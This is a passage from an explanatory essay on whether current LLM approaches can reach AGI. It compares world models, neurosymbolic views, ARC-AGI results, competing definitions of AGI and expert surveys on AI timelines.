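If the model were trained by the third step alone, the encoder could give every image the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse and add a penalty to prevent it. One such penalty, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions, which a constant embedding cannot match.

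The calculation never reconstructs an image because, as LeCun argues in the ECCV lecture, the next frame of a video depends on things that the current frame doesn't contain, such as whether somebody is about to walk into the room. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains that a JEPA need not devote capacity to changes in lighting or background. Planning is also faster, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models. It gives about 16 seconds per action for a JEPA called V-JEPA 2-AC and about 4 minutes for planning with generated images. But the planner in the fourth step bases each new prediction on earlier ones, so errors can accumulate in a long plan, much as LeCun fears they do in an LLM's answer.

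V-JEPA 2 dates from 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its planning version then learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to the paper's abstract, which Language Log reprints, robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place objects without training data from those laboratories.

Later models have become faster, with modest gains in planning. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports planning success rates of 71.2% for V-JEPA 2, 68.9% for LeWorldModel at six times the speed, and 75.8% for UniJEPA itself. *LeWAM* (October 2026) introduced a single model that can either act directly or use its predictions to choose among possible actions. A JEPA can also handle language. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, VL-JEPA, with 1.6 billion parameters, performs about as well on visual understanding as the best 2-billion-parameter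 models that combine images and text, and needs about a third as many decoding operations.

In May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved, with a version in Lean, that a JEPA can recover the real variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. The proof requires that those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data cover the possible states evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95 (1 would be perfect) when the data covered all positions evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. Current models were also brittle on a benchmark that LeCun's group released within days of the proof, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026).

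This is real progress in video and robotics, but it doesn't extend to research mathematics or large programming projects, where LLMs have advanced fastest. It therefore gives little basis for predicting which approach will reach AGI first.

### Rules and unfamiliar cases

Marcus's argument is older than LLMs. In an October 2025 lecture described by R&D World, he said that neural networks often have trouble with cases unlike those they were trained on, and that he had written about this in 1998. His example then was a network that learned to copy binary numbers ending in 0. When given a number ending in 1, it got the last digit wrong because no training example had a 1 in that place. The symbolic rule "output equals input" works for any number.

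In a neurosymbolic system, the network can make proposals while the rules give exact, repeatable results. Marcus argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that sequence prediction is only one of them. Sutton has publicly praised Marcus's criticism of LLMs, but the two want opposite remedies. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods with more computing power beat systems with human knowledge built in.

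Evidence for Marcus's diagnosis was still easy to find in May 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, had examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to play unfamiliar games without instructions. Both models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout and others from their training data. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its sixth move how to turn a container and how to pour paint, but never worked out that it had to do one before the other.

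Some direct evidence also supports hybrids. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. By the end of 2026, though, other entrants had far exceeded both scores.

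### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's objection to LLMs starts from a definition of AGI, which ARC Prize gives as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a model that passes a thousand exams after training for each one has shown skill, but not necessarily intelligence. The ARC-AGI tests therefore use abstract puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge and that should be new to the model.

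ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which a few examples illustrate a hidden rule. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on its private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI with no internet connection, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. But a small model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, also reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so some progress on these puzzles is possible without a huge store of text.

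ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that have no stated rules or goal. The score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 100%. If a human takes 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets 1%. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. Another set-up saves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses older material.

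| Date | Model | Standard set-up | With saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the view that LLMs cannot explore an unfamiliar world and plan in it.

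The test has limits as a measure of efficiency. It counts actions but not computing, and Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 at medium effort or higher. It also leaves out earlier training, and developers could prepare for the format once it was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less. Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's author, Guanghan Ning, thinks that training on similar games would explain the pattern, but he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

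### Learning after release

Sutton's objection would still apply even if an LLM solved every ARC-AGI puzzle, because a person who starts a new job keeps improving for years, while an LLM's weights generally stay fixed.

LLM developers respond to this argument by giving their models memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% because the model kept its chain of thought between moves and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. An entry by Alexis Fox and co-authors, which won first place among the papers in the 2026 contest, gave a model a full history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. With this kind of memory, a model can use what earlier moves revealed when choosing later ones, which is a kind of learning.

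It is unclear how far this goes. Notes work well for facts and explicit strategies, but a skill that takes long practice may be hard to write down. Many world models have the same limitation because they too rely on what they learned before release. In November 2026, a group including LeCun addressed it with a world model that adjusts while planning to surprises such as an object that weighs less than expected (NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026)).

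### One or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis accepts several of these criticisms without giving up on LLMs. In January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". According to Kahn, Hassabis said the gaps include learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His standard for AGI is also high, since it includes everything the human mind can do, up to the work of the greatest scientists and artists.

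Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in November 2025. He wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

This middle position fits the record well, since current methods keep producing large gains and the resulting systems still have recognisable gaps. It is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any advance can count afterwards as one of the missing breakthroughs. Hassabis's version is easier to check because he lists what is missing. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, reasoning and planning have improved greatly since January, but models' weights are still normally fixed after training.

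He also distinguished between proving a conjecture and thinking of an important new one, which he called much harder. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet that standard, because a human posed the conjecture in 1859. ARC Prize plans a similar test in ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will include tasks that require new ideas.

### What would count as a new architecture?

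People use "architecture" for at least four things: the design of the network, the task it is trained on, whether its weights change during use, and the rest of the system around it. Whether a system has a new architecture depends on which meaning is used.

| System | Network | Main training task | Weights change in use | Explicit symbolic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM on its own | Transformer | Predict tokens, then earn rewards | No | No |
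| LLM with a proof checker, memory and search | Transformer | Predict tokens, then earn rewards | No | Yes |
| V-JEPA 2 with a planner | Transformer | Predict embeddings | No | No |
| Sutton's continual learner | Undecided | Learn from its own experience | Yes | Not required |

LeCun's proposal is new in what the network learns to predict and in how the system plans. His best-known model, V-JEPA 2, is built from transformers, so it is not a new architecture if the term refers only to the network.

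The LLM with a proof checker, memory and search is harder to classify. A supporter of the sufficiency claim can say that the transformer does the difficult work, because it proposes every step and the checker only accepts or rejects them. The supporter can add that the model learned to use its tools through reinforcement learning, an existing training method, and that tools don't change the kind of model it is, just as a calculator doesn't change the kind of brain a mathematician has.

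Marcus's supporters can answer that he asked for this combination. The checker applies fixed symbolic rules, so the system is neurosymbolic by the usual definition. The checker also lets the system recover from errors, a possibility LeCun's formula leaves out, and long proofs would be much less reliable without it. The system gives less support to LeCun's own position, since it still writes tokens and has learned nothing from video.

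Changing one part at a time shows that both the model and the software around it affect scores. Saving its reasoning raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%. In the standard set-up, newer models raised the top score from 0.37% to 81.2% in nine months. Surrounding software isn't enough by itself. With a program hand-built for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

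Even a component inside the model can be ambiguous evidence about whether new architectures are needed. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Marcus can point out that the model succeeded by using symbols, and LeCun can point out that it needed a world model. A supporter of scaling can point out that a transformer produced both the symbols and the world model by writing tokens, without anyone having to build them in.

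## How different meanings of AGI produce disagreement

The word "AGI" is used as loosely as "architecture", and it causes more trouble because people attach dates to it. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

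Marcus was right about the definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither executive had given a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

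The term "AGI" has never had an agreed threshold. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it as the title of a book. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and the book's contributors wanted a name for machines with broad abilities. They were describing the range of a machine's abilities, not how good it was at each one. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes this point in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, where he says that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but general. He therefore thinks that AGI arrived years ago with language models. But the host of a World Economic Forum podcast described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which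 many researchers would call superintelligence.

### Four definitions and one declaration

The table compares definitions from four sources with what AI systems could do by December 2026. Huang appears twice because he gave no definition with his second declaration.

| Source | What AGI requires | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | All the cognitive abilities that people have | No |
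| OpenAI, 2018 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Jensen Huang, March 2026 | Building a company worth over $1 billion, even briefly | Not shown |
| Andrew Gordon Wilson, July 2026 | Solving most problems solvable on paper | Probably |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | Not stated | Cannot be judged |

Hassabis's standard is the hardest to meet. In January he called existing systems "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026). Models still don't meet it because they don't yet learn continuously the way people do.

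OpenAI defines AGI by the work it can do, and the evidence there is mixed. AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents. Huxiu also reports that Astra can handle 12-hour tasks alone if it has to succeed half the time, but only 70-minute tasks if it must succeed 80% of the time. Much valuable work is also physical, but Brockman seems to have had a narrower definition in mind. In the spring, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there", he described AGI as AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer, though still unevenly, according to R&D World.

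OpenAI has also used a financial definition of AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to check but is the wrong measure, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The companies have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed term.

Huang first declared that AGI had arrived in March, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. Fridman suggested that an AI would count as AGI if it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked how many years away that was. "I think it's now," Huang said. He added that Fridman had not said the company must last. An agent might build a simple app that billions of people used for 50 cents before it went out of business, but the odds of 100,000 such agents building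 Nvidia were "zero percent". Huang was describing a possibility, and no AI has yet done even the weaker feat. In the closest test so far, an AI running a small San Francisco shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. In September Huang cited Astra instead, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it.

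Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, set a standard for AGI that leaves out robots, and AI systems probably meet it. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to AGI Society. thezvi reported further evidence, a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge. It is still uncertain whether AI systems can solve "most" problems solvable on paper, because nobody has a list of all such problems.

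Someone using Wilson's definition can therefore announce AGI while someone using Hassabis's denies it, even if they agree about everything that Astra can and can't do. In expert surveys, too, the dates people give depend on the milestone described. People with different thresholds would go on disagreeing until a system had passed the highest of them, so their disagreement doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived. Huxiu argues that it does, because the arguments would stop if AGI had arrived.

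### What LeCun and Hassabis meant by "general"

The best-known argument about the word began on 15 December 2025, when The Information Bottleneck released an interview with LeCun (*EP20*, 2025). He said there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because people lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

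Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). But he agreed with LeCun that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, which is the practical lesson of the "no free lunch" theorem.

A panel of three on/off switches has 8 possible settings. If a hidden rule labels each setting "yes" or "no", there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A learner that has seen the correct labels for seven settings is left with two rules that fit, one giving "yes" for the eighth setting and one giving "no". If all 256 rules are equally likely, no learner can do better than chance on that last setting. Real learners do better because some rules are more likely than others in the real world and the learners are built to expect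 those rules, which is a kind of specialisation.

Hassabis based his own case on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a real computer can. He argued that a general system's architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and that both human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, as well as science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

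The two claims are compatible. LeCun meant that no mind is equally good at every possible problem, and Hassabis meant that some minds can learn an enormous range of things. So the argument over whether general intelligence exists was mostly about words. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) quotes a 2022 Facebook post in which LeCun had drawn the same distinction. He said there was no such thing as AGI, but "human-level AI" might be a useful goal.

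Comparing a system to a Turing machine also can't show whether it has reached AGI. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could run any program too, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on how much time and data a system needs to find the right program for itself. Hassabis counted today's foundation models as approximate Turing machines and still thought they fell well short of AGI.

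The real disagreement was about methods and dates. LeCun said that turning the world into tokens would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that people who predicted AGI within a year or two were "completely delusional". That month, Legg had said a "minimal AGI", meaning agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. LeCun and Legg were also using different definitions, since a minimal AGI might fall well short of a human mind.

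LeCun and three colleagues later proposed a replacement in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define their target as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill in gaps where humans are incapable. This definition emphasizes the skills a system can acquire rather than those it already has. But "anything important" is nearly as broad as the definitions it was meant to replace, and applying it requires someone to decide what is important.

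### An attempt to measure AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), written by 33 researchers and technologists, defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together.

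| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
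| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was on a shopping list mentioned earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
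| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers hide this weakness with long inputs and external search, and call these workarounds "capability contortions". Instead of supplying a fixed dataset, they let anyone grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

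Critics have concentrated on how the scores for separate abilities are combined. Reynolds asks in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a model could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using a simple average and proposes a measure that accounts for how evenly the abilities have developed.

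However, no formula avoids the difficulty. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total from 57% to 0%. If the model then earned one point for memory storage, the geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while the same small improvement would raise the ordinary average only from 57% to 58%.

The choice of abilities matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its generality score. An AI with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the ten-part structure of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because nobody can quietly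 narrow it after seeing a model's results, but notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Nobody appears to have published a full score for a newer model. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the numbers from the original paper. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would earn the adaptation point that GPT-5 missed, but that is only one point out of 100. The ten points for memory storage would be harder to award, because graders would have to decide whether keeping notes counts as memory or as a workaround for lacking it.

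Agreeing on a measure didn't settle the public argument either. Marcus was one of the 33 authors, but when Huang made his announcement, Marcus applied a different test, a list of ten tasks he had written with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Completing eight would count as strong evidence of generality. The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. It then applied its own definition from August 2025 and declared that AGI was here, though "barely competent".

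### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

Some researchers think that better definitions are the wrong remedy. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the idea makes six existing problems in AI research worse:

- It creates an illusion of consensus, because people use the same word for different goals.
- It encourages bad science, since vague claims are hard to refute.
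- It presents choices about values as purely technical ones.
- It lets money, fashion or luck select goals that nobody has justified.
- It allows researchers to promise generality and put off saying what a system is for.
- It leaves affected communities and other disciplines out of the decision.

They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more kinds of people help choose them. They argue that even a proper definition would not justify keeping AGI as the goal, because a single unifying goal conflicts with having many, and because "intelligence" and "generality" carry so much cultural weight that the term would feed hype however carefully anyone defined it.

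The events of September 2026 support the first complaint, and Forrester's reaction suggests that a careful definition doesn't stop the arguments. The paper is less convincing about how much would improve without the word. Companies would still chase benchmark scores and own most of the computing power. A term that covers breadth can also be useful, because a machine that can do nearly every job raises different questions from one that does a single job very well. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a compromise by keeping AGI for human-level ability and giving other milestones their own names, such as "Recursive AI" for systems that can do all of AI research and "Replacement AI" for systems that make human labour obsolete.

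### Separating architecture from timing

Even with an agreed definition, people often run together the questions of method and timing. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | AGI around 2030 or sooner | AGI later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | Dario Amodei | Someone who expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow scaling for decades |
| Present methods fall short | Demis Hassabis | Yann LeCun |

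Amodei and LeCun fit the common assumption that doubting LLMs means expecting a long wait for AGI, but Hassabis doesn't. A month after Hassabis and LeCun quarreled, Fortune grouped them together as experts who denied that LLMs were a path to human-level intelligence, though Hassabis also gave AGI an even chance of arriving within the decade. Vinyals is hard to place in the table because he thinks AGI in some sense may already be here and that today's models still lack something important.

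The blogger Scott Alexander defends the lower-left position in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks how big a change would be needed. LeCun rejects LLMs but keeps deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. So the missing advance might be about as large as the transformer of 2017, or as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

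To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T years more. One common version puts the chance of waiting longer than another t years at T/(T + t), and it reproduces his figures:

| Latest advance of that size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
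| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander stresses the 25% column, which gives a 25% chance that a new paradigm will arrive within three to five years. People who believe in LLMs expect to wait about that long for AGI, so he argues that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI as remote. He doesn't mention that the same formula leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. He considers the estimates cautious because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI is starting to help them.

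His own list of discoveries shows how wide the range is. He dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, to 1967. A forecaster applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of the next advance by 1985, but that advance, deep learning, didn't come until 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the example doesn't refute it, but it shows that the median is a poor guide to when an advance will actually come.

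The calculation also assumes that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs. If there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years, and a 50% chance that it is the right one, the chance of having the right paradigm by then is 12.5%, and it would still have to be scaled up. Alexander expects scaling to be quick because companies already own the computers, but that depends on whether the new method suits them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the argument that deep learning revived partly because hardware good at parallel processing happened to be available. A method that needed a different kind of chip would not have that advantage.

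He ends with a stronger claim, that if LLMs stop improving, companies will try existing alternatives, and progress will resume at the old rate after a few months of confusion. The switch to reasoning models when gains from pretraining slowed supports this. But those models were still transformers, trained by a method that developers already knew. If LeCun or Marcus is right about what is missing, the replacement would have to be less familiar, and a working one may not exist yet.

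## What surveys of AI experts show

Quotes from a few famous people, such as Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun, can't show how opinion is distributed across a field. A survey can if the right people answer and understand the question in the same way, but surveys about AGI have had trouble with both.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its president, Francesca Rossi, recruited 24 experienced researchers to write a report on 17 topics in AI research, and the society surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

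The AAAI (2025) report, published in March, had 475 survey respondents. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, and about 20% were students. The answers therefore reflect academic opinion more than opinion inside the companies that train the largest models.

Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% almost certainly comes from fewer than the full 475 people. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. For some other topics, the number of respondents can be inferred from the reported percentages. For AI agents, AAAI gives shares of 29.34%, 54.49% and 68.86%, which match 49, 91 and 115 people out of 167. If the share who answered on AGI fell between those for reasoning and embodied AI, the 76% is based on about 147 to 261 people.

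The main weakness is that respondents selected themselves, first by replying to the survey and then by choosing the topic. The small sample matters less. If the 147 people had been picked at random, the margin of error around 76% would be about 7 percentage points, which would still leave a clear majority. AAAI warns about this self-selection bias for embodied AI, and again in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, its chapter on hype, whose questions 36% of respondents answered. Doubters may have been more eager than enthusiasts to give their views on AGI, or less eager.

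The wording is also imprecise. "Unlikely" could mean a 30% chance to one respondent and a 1% chance to another. The question gave no date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could give the same answer as someone who expected it to take a century.

What counted as "current AI approaches" was changing when AAAI asked about them. The report's chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models" as research that was addressing the weaknesses of LLMs. A respondent who thought AGI would need such models might have counted them as a current approach or as something new, and their answer would depend on which they chose.

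Only the first of the four positions on AGI clearly implies the answer "likely". People who think one or two advances are missing can answer "unlikely", and so can people who think LLMs are the wrong path. Hassabis and LeCun would both belong to the 76%, based on the views they expressed in January 2026, even though their timelines differ.

Other answers suggest what many respondents thought was missing. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the methods in a system that reasoned like a human would have to be symbolic. On factual accuracy, 73% rated research on new neural network designs as important or very important. These views are close to Marcus's and suggest that most respondents wanted more than minor changes.

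The respondents seem to have considered AGI possible. TechSpot reported that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies developed it, and that 70% opposed halting AGI research until complete safety measures existed. When it came to priorities, 77% favored systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI, which 23% put first.

### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

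Most readers learned of the result secondhand. The Decoder's article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the question accurately, but its headline replaced "current AI approaches" with "language models" and left out "scaling up".

The first change does little harm, because anyone who doubts that scaling any current approach will produce AGI must also doubt that scaling language models will. Leaving out "scaling up" matters more, because a researcher can believe that bigger LLMs won't be enough and still expect AGI to be an LLM with something added. The New York Times also left out scaling in a passage reprinted in Goforth's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?* It told readers that more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods used to build today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI.

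Two other headlines went further. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented doubt that the path goes far enough as a judgement that it is the wrong one. Three-quarters of respondents became general agreement in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Both outlets gave 475 as the number of people behind the 76%. Live Science also reported that most of the researchers believed companies had reached a dead end that money would not get them out of, which goes well beyond what the 76% can show.

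The article's strongest language came from interviews. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, told Live Science that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". He argued that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. His technical argument is serious, but the survey can't show how many respondents shared it.

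Some reports kept closer to the survey question. ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025), a copy of an article from the Spanish newspaper El País, kept both the reference to scaling up current approaches and the two answer options. Fortune (2025) carried a news-agency report that a majority of academics appeared to back LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. The majority did agree with him on that point, but the survey result does not support his preference for world models or his view of how long AGI will take.

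The survey is also nearly two years old, so it is evidence of what respondents thought in early 2025. At the time, METR estimated that the best models could complete software tasks that take people about 40 minutes. The respondents may still hold the same view, since someone can be impressed by LLMs' progress since then and still doubt that continuing the same approach will lead to AGI.

### Tasks, occupations and leading questions

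In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and found that their forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another question was about the full automation of labour, which would be possible once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for that was a 50% chance by 2116.

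An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second milestone cannot come later than the first. The survey's researchers were surprised to find a gap of 69 years between the forecasts for the two. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something like translating a page, and "occupation" of everything a nurse does, including work that isn't in the job description.

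People who cite the survey tend to give the earlier date, 2047, without the later one, 2116. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047 as evidence that researchers expect slower progress than technology executives. The contrast would have looked far greater with 2116. The survey's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because its respondents had not yet seen a reasoning model.

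The wording of the question still matters. If half of a group defined AGI in terms of tasks and the other half in terms of occupations, their dates could form one peak in the 2040s and another in the 2110s. The two halves would look like rival camps even if they agreed about everything AI could do in any given year.

In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers in the survey saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist perspective. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected that the risk questions were written from the point of view of people who already feared a catastrophe.

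Dietterich later served on the panel behind the AAAI report, whose survey had leading questions of its own. One, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", assumes that public perception of AI differs from reality and that the difference does harm, and 90% of those who answered chose some kind of harm. On the previous question, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches the reality. AAAI took this to mean that people overrate AI. Most respondents probably did mean that, since the chapter is about hype, but anyone who thought the public underrated AI would also have had to disagree.

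### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel to improve on earlier surveys. It surveys the same people every month, defines its milestones in detail, and words most questions so that it can score the answers later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) says that little previous work had mapped the full range of views among experts and the public.

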